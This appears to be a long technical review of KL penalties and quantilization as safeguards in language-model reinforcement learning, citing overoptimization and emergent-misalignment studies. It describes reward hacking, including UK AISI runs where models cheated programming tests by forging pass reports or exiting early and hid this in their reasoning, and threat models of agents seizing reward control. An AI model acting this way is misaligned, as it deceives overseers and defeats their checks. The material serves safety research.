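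Selecting for high scores can also favor bad text, even when the distribution is mostly good and the model imitates it perfectly. Suppose one scientific report in 1,000 is a fabrication with a spectacular result, while one honest report in 10,000 has a spectacular result. If the proxy reward scores spectacular results highest, about 91% of the top-scoring reports are fabrications. Sampling only from the top-scoring reports is quantilization with q = 0.0011, and it makes fabrications 909 times as likely, the maximum the ratio cap allows. Asking a model for the work of an extraordinarily capable biologist has a similar risk. Few such biologists exist, so the model might instead write as a fictional one, or as a deceptive AI posing as one.

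### A KL limit measured from an imitator

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines imitation errors in detail. It considers an agent with an imperfect reward and a limit on its KL divergence from a base policy, and compares using a trusted policy as the base with using a model that imitates that policy. "Trusted" means only that the people whose actions the policy represents avoid the particular outcomes the designer is worried about.

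They first observe that an agent's KL divergence from the trusted people can be large even when the divergences between the people and the imitator and between the agent and the imitator are both small. Suppose the people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. Averaged over the people's actions, as in pretraining, the divergence between the people and the imitator is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes presses the button and they never do.

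The main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This imitator considers every computer program that might describe the people's behavior. It gives each program a prior weight that halves with each additional bit of length, then adjusts the weights according to how well each program predicts the people's actions. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

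The imitator cannot be sure what people would do in a situation unlike any in its data. For every program that predicts them well, there is a slightly longer program that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, and then takes whatever actions earn a nearly maximal reward. The event might be the first time the agent's next action would send an email to the White House. The data contain no evidence against the longer program, because the event has not happened yet.

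The twin needs extra code to recognize the event, compute the reward, search for a good policy and determine when the search has succeeded. If this code takes Δ bits, the twins together keep at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's probability. Once the event occurs, the agent can follow the twins' policy for the rest of its existence with a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats. If the divergence were measured from the people's own behavior instead of the imitator's, it would be infinite for any plan that included an act they would never commit.

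The extra code can be short even if the resulting behavior is elaborate, because "maximize the sum of the rewards" is a short instruction. Cohen and colleagues worry about agents that can permanently secure a nearly maximal reward only by taking control of the reward away from people. Such an agent would have to be capable enough to discover this, and in 2024 they considered existing systems too weak to show the full failure.

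More training data barely helps. The amount of data affects the bound only indirectly, because the simplest unprecedented event becomes more complex as simple events occur. That complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem's relevance to a real system depends on the total KL divergence over the system's lifetime. Ten nats is about 14 bits, which is too few to encode a search program. But if an agent drifted by 10 nats in each of 1,000 successive answers, its total would be 10,000 nats, enough for about 1.8 kilobytes of extra code. However, a real language model is not a Solomonoff inductor, and nobody knows how much probability it gives to such policies.

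A ratio cap protects against the twins, as against other rare acts, much better than a KL limit does. If their plan has a probability of about one in a billion (30 bits) under the imitator's beliefs, a KL limit of 21 nats would let the agent follow it every time, while a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses among whole plans would almost never follow it. Cohen and colleagues cite Taylor and call quantilization closely related to their subject, but their theorem is about KL limits.

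Total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some outcomes to others, is an alternative to KL divergence but performs worse. Under a limit on total variation, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the reward, even if the base distribution perfectly imitates the trusted people. With a finite KL divergence, actions that have zero probability under the base distribution at least keep zero probability.

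### The silent teacher

To see whether the same thing happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, played the student and was also the reference model for the teacher. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier rated how positive the reply was, and the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

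The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but could not find a suitable weight. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, while a strong one kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

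With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earns 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many fit into one conversation, and the agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly the whole budget on the switch to silence and managed it only part of the time.

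GPT-3.5 compared transcripts from the trained agents and from Mixtral. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the teacher with less optimization.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

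A policy that is 10 nats from Mixtral could be Mixtral conditioned on an event that occurs in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is further from the people who wrote the training data than it is from Mixtral. Their inference rests on a judgment about the data, which they did not measure, but it fits the theory that imitators give too much probability to simple behavior.

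The experiment also shows why the average divergence per token can mislead. When the researchers allowed longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token fell, but the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agents were silent more often.

The harm was mild, and the experiment did not test the whole argument. In the theorem, high-reward policies are simple because a program can define them by the reward they maximize, but silence is simple for another reason, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a forum post about the paper, compared the result to adversarial images, in which a tiny change fools a classifier. The commenter suggested applying the KL penalty to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens, since a strange conversation may look strange in summary even if each token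 seems ordinary.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda developed in 2022. The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the people it imitates, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

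| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a short answer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Give a long answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Insult the user | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask a person for help | – | – | 0.10 |

If the two hypotheses were equally credible, a Bayesian imitator would average them and insult the user 2.5% of the time, and an agent could then make the insult more likely. The pessimistic imitator assigns the insult zero probability, so any agent with a finite KL divergence from it never insults the user.

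As long as the set contains the true description of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Every log ratio is then at least as large relative to the imitator as it is relative to the people, so a KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the people. The same is true of a ratio cap, and Taylor's bound would then be a multiple of the cost of the people's real behavior. The true description stays in the set with high probability if it was among the hypotheses from the start and the designer sets a low enough credibility threshold.

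The agent asks for help less and less over time, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. An ensemble of trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

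They also accept that the method could limit what a very capable system achieves. Commenters on the forum post disagreed about how serious this is. One argued that anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behavior to it too, and that normal behavior isn't always safe. Another replied that rewards extend further, because people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never take the steps that led to it.

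### The case for a pretrained model

A pretrained model is nevertheless a broad record of ordinary human behavior. A designer who writes rules by hand has to anticipate each hazard, while text by millions of people contains much common sense that nobody thought to state as a rule. Hubinger and colleagues add that there is no reason to expect a model that imitates particular people to be more capable than they are. A good predictor can also produce what people absent from its training data would write, including more capable people, while staying within what some human could produce.

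*LMPriors* (2022) tested this common sense in a game in which a robot has to reach a goal on an island. Entering the water was unsafe, but the robot's reward did not account for this. The researchers had a language model judge the robot's decisions and converted its answers into extra rewards, from −1 to 0.95, according to the distance from the water. During training, the number of times the robot entered the water fell from about 8,278 to 2,917. Because the language model was used as a judge rather than a base distribution, the result supports only the claim that such models contain useful knowledge about safety. The robot still entered the water thousands of times, and a designer could easily have written a rule for this one hazard.

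Better pretraining may also improve the base distribution. In overoptimization experiments that Hubinger and colleagues discuss, larger language models reached higher true reward mainly because they started from a higher level. This would be expected if fine-tuning adjusts a prior and larger models have better priors. But the result concerns average quality, and Taylor's bound also depends on rare harms that hardly affect an average.

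### Staying close to a safe model

If a reference model is already safe, a KL penalty may keep later training from making it unsafe. A particular concern is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a KL penalty as one of the more promising defenses. It cites a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which the penalty suppressed the misbehavior on unrelated tasks.

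The protection was fragile, though, because even a little further training without the penalty let the misbehavior spread. A developer who releases a model's weights cannot make later users keep the penalty. Even a developer who keeps control of the model would need a similar defense in every later round of training that could cause the problem.

The penalty also made it much harder for models to learn harmless tasks that required answers they initially gave low probability. It penalizes unfamiliar behavior whether or not the behavior is harmful, so a weight strong enough to block the misbehavior can block useful learning too. Other defenses add the unwanted trait during training, either inside the network or through its instructions, so that training does less to build the trait into the model itself. *In-Training Defenses* also examines LDIFS, a method that penalizes changes in the model's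 internal features instead of its output probabilities, and the mixing of safety examples into the training data.

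## Long tasks and repeated training

Taylor's guarantee covers a single choice, but an agent that trades shares or writes software makes many choices in a row. Its developer can limit each choice or the task as a whole. When training runs in several stages, the developer can measure drift from the original model or from the latest one. If the limit applies only to each choice, or drift is measured only from the latest model, many small permitted steps can add up to a very large one.

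### Each choice or the whole plan

Taylor's 2015 post on the cost bound describes two independent games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that many points. Under the base distribution, both numbers are uniformly random. With q = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always names numbers above 0.875. An agent that quantilizes the two games together picks at random among all pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

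Suppose all the harm comes from pairs in which both numbers exceed 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries on average. Quantilizing each number separately produces one every time, so the expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution. Quantilizing the pair as a whole produces one in 8 tries on average, so the expected harm is 8 times that of the base distribution.

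Caps on successive steps multiply, so twenty steps with a cap of 2 each can make a sequence of actions 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as it is under the reference model. For example, a coding agent might make twenty small changes that are harmless alone but together open a security hole. If the reference model makes each change half the time, independently of the others, all twenty occur together in about one task in a million. A cap of 2 per step lets the agent make all of them in every task.

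A cap on the whole task prevents this but leaves little room for improvement. A total cap of 100, spread evenly over twenty steps, comes to only 1.26 per step. If Taylor's agent names twenty numbers instead of two, the base distribution earns 10 points on average. Quantilizing each number with q = 1/8 earns 18.75 points, while quantilizing the whole list with the same q earns only about 12.1. MIRI lists poor behavior in repeated games as a weakness of ordinary quantilizers, and this is one way it can arise.

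Quantilizing each game separately is safe if the total harm is the sum of the harm in each game, because a cap of 8 per game then raises each term, and therefore the sum, at most eightfold. Taylor warns that this assumption can fail badly and gives the example of an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute. The base distribution buys half the time and sells half the time. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and after a million trades it runs the record as a program.

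If the AI's trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI, the computer launches it. Yet no single trade is more than twice as likely as before, so a designer who assumed that the harms from each trade simply add up would conclude that the expected harm had at most doubled. Taylor acknowledges that quantilizing each trade separately would not produce this pattern, but a designer relying on that assumption would approve even an AI that did produce it. Taylor leaves open whether a weaker assumption could permit separate quantilization and still rule out the hidden program.

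### Corrupted rewards

Tom Everitt and colleagues applied quantilization to agents that move through an environment, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, which is wrong in a few corrupt states. An ordinary reinforcement learner tends to settle in the state with the highest observed reward, and that state may be corrupt.

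The simple version of their quantilizer explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If m of the N states are corrupt, a threshold of δ = 1 − √(m/N) keeps the long-run average true reward within

1 − (1 − √(m/N))²

of the best possible. With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is 0.968 and the shortfall is at most about 0.06. The proof assumes that the agent can reach and remain in any state, and that high rewards are common enough for at least 32 states to pass this threshold. The agent then picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time.

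The protection works because only a small fraction of the high-scoring states are corrupt. The base distribution is uniform over states, so no trusted human is involved.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value, and softmax weights actions exponentially by estimated value, much as the tilted distribution does.

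| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizers (three thresholds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, a random choice among the five high-reward tiles would earn 0.72 on average, which is close to the quantilizers' results. Individual runs varied widely, because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed there.

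Softmax did badly because it randomizes over actions. If one action leads to a good state and a hundred others lead to a corrupt one, a random action almost always leads to the corrupt state, whereas choosing randomly between the two states leads there half the time. Sampling among whole plans can fail for the same reason. When many routes pass through one corrupt state, most high-scoring plans may get their reward from it. In Taylor's terms, a uniform distribution over plans already has a high expected cost in such an environment, so a bound that is a multiple of that cost guarantees little.

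Everitt and colleagues therefore designed a general agent that samples among policies whose rewards come from different states. The agent must first evaluate every possible policy, and they present it "for theoretical purposes only". Its guarantee is also weak when it must spend most of its time traveling between rewarding states.

### Quantilal control

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy extended Taylor's worst-case reasoning to finite decision processes. In such a process, an agent moves among finitely many states, its actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and later rewards count for less. Kosoy adds a hidden penalty to each state. The penalty is never negative, and its average under a reference policy is at most 1. The "quantilal" policy π has the highest guaranteed value of the reward minus η times the penalty, where η is a weight that the designer sets. That guaranteed value is

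The objective for a policy π is its average reward minus η times the largest ratio, across all states, of the time π spends in a state to the time the reference policy spends there.

Kosoy's method thus restricts how often the agent visits each state rather than how it chooses each action. A robot that is only 1.1 times as likely as its reference policy to turn left at each junction is about 50 times as likely to make 41 left turns in a row. If that route is the only way to reach a street, the robot's time there also rises about 50-fold, and the formula includes the full increase. Laidlaw and colleagues later used a chi-squared divergence to penalize the same kind of drift.

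Kosoy first showed how to approximate the quantilal policy and then, in *computing an exact quantilal policy*, how to find it exactly with a linear program. The unknowns are the guaranteed value and the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. These shares must add to 1, agree with the environment's transition probabilities, and be zero in states that the reference policy never visits. For every other state, the guaranteed value may not exceed the average reward minus η times that state's ratio. The program chooses the shares that maximize the guaranteed value. Dividing an action's share by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action there.

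The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, as it does for ordinary optimization. But the designer must know how the environment works, and the hidden penalty must depend only on the current state. The stock-trading example meets the second condition only if each state records every earlier trade, which would require more than 2^1,000,000 states. The same difficulty arises with language models, because each possible sequence of preceding text would be a separate state.

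### Tokens, responses and tasks

The per-token KL penalties in language-model training add up, on average, to the divergence of the whole response. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) notes that this holds even when responses vary in length, as long as the end-of-response marker counts as a token.

Averaging the KL divergence over tokens gives a different penalty from summing it. An average of 0.01 nats per token is a total of 1 nat for a 100-token answer and 300 nats for a 30,000-token chain of reasoning. Penalizing each token separately also differs from penalizing the whole response, because an early token affects what the model writes later. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) splits the gradient of the response-level divergence into a token's direct effect and its effect on the divergence of later tokens. A purely local penalty omits the second effect.

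Whether a limit applies to each token, each response or the whole task matters even more for a ratio cap. For example, a task might consist of 20 responses of 500 tokens each, and the reference model might carry out a particular plan once in a billion tasks.

| A cap of 2 applies to each | Largest ratio over the task | Highest chance of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 2^10,000 | No limit |
| Response | About 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
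| Task | 2 | 1 in 500 million |

A forum commenter suggested that the KL penalty mostly works at the level of sentences, preventing gibberish but hardly restraining long-term plans. A model could then write elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) gives a relevant formula, in which the divergence of a complete output is the divergence in the choice of action plus the average divergence in the wording, given the action. If the reward depends only on the action, the best policy keeps the reference model's wording for each action and differs only in how often it chooses each one.

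Suppose a reference model cheats on the tests in one programming task out of 1,000. A fine-tuned model that always cheats but is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence from it of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however long the program is. Over 2,000 tokens, that is about 0.0035 nats per token, so the text can look ordinary. At β = 0.05, the total penalty is 0.35 points of reward. The penalty therefore does restrain plans, contrary to the strongest form of the commenter's view, but it grows only with the logarithm of a plan's rarity.

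*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a related weakness in training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the final answer incurs the KL penalty at far fewer tokens than changing the reasoning does, so the penalty favors a model that changes mainly its final answer and leaves its reasoning almost unchanged.

### When the environment answers

An agent that searches the web or runs code alternates between writing text and receiving replies from its environment. Given the same exchange so far, the environment's next reply has the same probability whichever model wrote the agent's part. The reply probabilities therefore cancel in the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and only those of the agent's own tokens remain. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the penalties at each state add up to a KL divergence over the full trajectory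 if later penalties are not discounted. *RE-Searcher* (2025) trained a search agent with a KL penalty and excluded the search tool's output from the training loss.

In principle, a developer can still keep Taylor's bound by capping the ratio for a complete exchange, with a cost function that includes everything that happens in the environment. Limiting each turn separately gives much weaker protection. Making a one-in-a-billion plan certain requires 20.7 nats, so a limit of 2 nats per turn allows it after eleven turns.

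The penalty also does not measure the effects of an action. Replacing a command that copies a file with one that deletes it may change a single token. If the reference model often writes either command at that point, the change adds little to the penalty, even when the file is the only copy.

### Replacing the reference model

Drift can also accumulate during training. Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the latest trained model and measure KL divergence from there. The forum commenter who called the KL penalty accidental quantilization warned that repeated small departures of this kind lose quantilization's safety benefits.

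If every stage reaches its exact optimum, which is the tilted distribution, the exponential factors multiply to exp(k · r/β) after k stages. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) concludes that k stages at weight β have the same optimum as a single stage at β/k. The example below shows the stages for answers A to D with β = 5.

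| Stage | Chance of D | KL from current reference model | KL from original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 56.9% | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 86.4% | 0.21 | 3.61 |
| 5 | 96.8% | 0.06 | 4.32 |

A developer who measured only the distance from the current reference model would never see more than 0.31 nats. The five distances add up to 0.80 nats, less than a fifth of the final distance from the original model. The developer can still measure that final distance if they keep the original model.

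Quantilizers have the same problem. Taking the top half of the base distribution, then the top half of what remains, and so on for five rounds is the same as quantilizing once with q = 1/32.

The Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the reference model this way when training its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a KL weight of 0.001 and a new reference model every 400 steps in the first stage of reinforcement learning. The second stage kept most of these settings and lasted 1,700 steps, long enough for four replacements on the same schedule. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because the researchers found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

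*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kimi k1.5 also had an iteratively updated reference model. In the paper's own experiments, a model averaged 46.58 on five mathematics benchmarks when its reference model was periodically replaced, compared with 32.96 when the reference model stayed fixed. On tasks where a program can check the answer, a fixed reference model can hold back useful learning.

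Replacing the reference model does not always make overoptimization worse, although the formula suggests that it only weakens the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a stronger reward model as the judge of true quality. They compared training at β = 0.06 with a fixed reference model to training at β = 0.3 with repeated resets, which should have the same optimum after five stages. The proxy rewards were similar at that point, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. For a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries was 78.1% with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference model.

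The researchers attribute this to the path that training takes. Continuing each stage after the reward levels off seems to produce models whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly, and the reward model is more accurate for such models. Gradually lowering β with a fixed reference model, on a schedule with the same theoretical optima, helped less. On a set of general instructions, however, resets beat the fixed penalty for only one of three model sizes, and by half a percentage point. These results concern average quality, not rare harms.

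## What the penalty does in practice, and its removal

Most of the results so far concern the exact optimum under a KL penalty, and training may not reach that optimum. Experiments show that the penalty helps less in real training runs than its wide use would suggest, and by 2026 many developers of reasoning models and agents had stopped using it.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a model moves away from its reference model. Because human judgments would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimized a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the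 results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d),

where a and b depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats.

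Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. The gold score fell more slowly with larger proxies. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at roughly the same KL divergence regardless of the language model's size.

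The formula for reinforcement learning can also be used to estimate how much fresh labels would help. Suppose developers split training into k rounds and retrain the reward model on fresh labels for each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up across rounds, the peak becomes k times as high and occurs at k² times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to stop holding when k is large.

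Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and also far more to lower it. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The researchers concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. They also noted that a very small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior substantially while adding little KL divergence, a weakness that the one-in-a-billion act illustrates.

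### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues then trained models with several values of β. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. A model held at some divergence by the penalty was about as good as one trained without it and stopped at the same divergence. The researchers therefore likened the penalty to early stopping, and they set β to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

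The theory predicts the higher proxy score, since the tilted distribution has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. In this experiment, the additional proxy reward was all error. A penalty can still remove the need to stop training at the right moment, but the developer has to choose β instead, and the best value depends on the same unknown peak.

PPO somewhat restrained even the runs without a penalty, because it discourages large changes from a recent version of the model. This slows the drift from the original model and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Hilton's remark that developers might do without the penalty relied on the same feature of PPO.

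Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty may depend heavily on training settings, which they mostly left at their defaults. The gold model was also an imperfect substitute for people, and the experiment measured average scores, so it could not show whether the penalty reduces rare harms. The paper cites Taylor among those who had proposed ways to reduce overoptimization, so OpenAI researchers working on this problem knew of Taylor's work by 2022, three years after Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty.

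### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues still found overoptimization in DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, used seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, models performed best after training on only a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of the first pass.

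The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. Unlike in their experiments, the size of the language model mattered. The smallest model drifted furthest and overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO.

Under tighter KL budgets, changes in a summary's probability depended more heavily on its length, so a strong penalty did not ensure that the model's limited drift went toward real quality. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model that has little capacity or is allowed little drift relies on the simplest feature that predicts people's choices.

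### How much drift the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the best KL divergence depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

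σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about any others. On average, about 2pM of those answers are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve rises only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

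The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If one answer in 100 is relevant to a prompt, 600 comparisons support a budget of about 2.6 nats, and 300,000 support about 8.7 nats. A larger budget cannot raise the limit and may lead to overoptimization.

To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M between those two numbers. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two logarithmic rules, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a sampled approximation to the tilted distribution, but did not train policies with reinforcement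 learning, which may behave differently.

### Cheating at different penalty weights

More recent experiments have varied β, the weight on the KL penalty, while measuring reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports experiments on a one-billion-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts. Raising β kept the model closer to its reference model but also reduced exploration. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far a model moves but treats all directions alike. Its own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher gold score than any penalty weight tested.

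In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models very hard programming problems with tests that could be cheated in three ways. A program could return an object that compares as equal to every other object, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to "passed". The researchers described these tricks in the instructions and asked the models not to use them.

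The researchers trained four models with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four learned to cheat at most of these values. In further runs with β up to 0.1, one model learned to cheat sooner and more consistently when β was lower. The penalty therefore slowed learning to cheat but did not reliably prevent it.

A rough calculation suggests why. Passing the tests earned 4 points. If the reference model used a trick once in a million attempts, a model that always used it would be 13.8 nats away from the reference. The penalty would then be 0.28 points at β = 0.02 and 1.4 points at β = 0.1. The training algorithm rescales rewards, so these figures are only a guide, but the reward for cheating is much larger than the penalty.

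Whether a model learned to cheat also depended on what it already tended to do, since reinforcement learning can strengthen a trick only after the model has tried it. In another experiment, Golechha and colleagues left the tricks out of the instructions and instead trained the models beforehand on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the tricks. Even with β at zero, only two of the four models learned to cheat.

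In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI repeated the comparison with three random seeds for one model and added a second model. The models again learned to cheat both with and without the penalty. Their written reasoning was less likely to reveal the cheating when the penalty was used, probably because the penalty also applies to the reasoning text.

The β set in a program may not have exactly the effect that theory predicts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that incorrect ways of computing the penalty's gradient are common in widely used software libraries. One mistake is to add the log ratio of each sampled answer to the training loss and differentiate it directly. The gradient of ln π(y), averaged over the model's own answers, is zero, so this version adds noise but on average does not pull the model back. Results for a particular β can therefore also depend on the software.

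### Recipes without the penalty

In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that the penalty is disappearing from recipes for agents that use tools. Many earlier recipes for reasoning models had already left it out. Most RLHF still uses the penalty, which has become less common mainly where a program can check the result.

*GLM-5* (2026), which describes the Chinese model of the same name, removes the KL term from an existing training method "to accelerate RL improvement". According to UK AISI, DAPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, also omits the penalty by default. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a command-line terminal, sets the penalty to zero and notes that the formula for the tilted distribution does not describe its objective.

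Accounts differ on whether the Kimi models use a KL penalty. Lambert says that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model, and cites the developer's report on K3. UK AISI names Kimi and DeepSeek as developers that use a KL penalty or a similar per-token term. That description fits the older Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which both had reference models.

TMax, another recipe for terminal agents, has no KL penalty. Lambert, one of its developers, says that in their tests a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. *Tmax* (2026) reports that runs often collapsed after 300 steps, and that more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, larger groups of sampled answers and more reliable test environments all helped. With better infrastructure alone, a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps could train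 smoothly to 1,000.

These collapses have a different cause from the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task. The program that generates its text computes slightly different probabilities from the program that trains it, and to save time, developers also train on attempts that an older version of the model began. As a result, the training samples do not quite come from the current model. Lambert considers this mismatch, rather than drift from the original model, the main cause of failure in such training.

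Some recipes still use the penalty for part of training. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model learned to write database queries with β at 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterward. Without any penalty, the entropy of its answers fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and its accuracy stopped improving earlier. The aim was to keep the model trying different answers, which is one of the penalty's original purposes but not the one closest to Taylor's.

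### Whether checkable rewards remove the need

Lambert's main argument for the change is that rewards a program can check are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. There is little room for error in checking a proof or comparing a number with the known answer. But many agent tasks have much weaker checks. The TMax developers used another AI model to review 14,601 of their automatically generated tasks. It classified 76.4% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% as giving away the answer. Training on the repaired tasks raised the score on one benchmark from 59.8 to 65.6.

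Some checks also rely on a language model's judgment. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with another model checking each answer against a list of criteria. With a weaker checker, which agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgments, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's scores for the answers improved much less and leveled off. A checker that agreed with the panel 92% of the time reduced this reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

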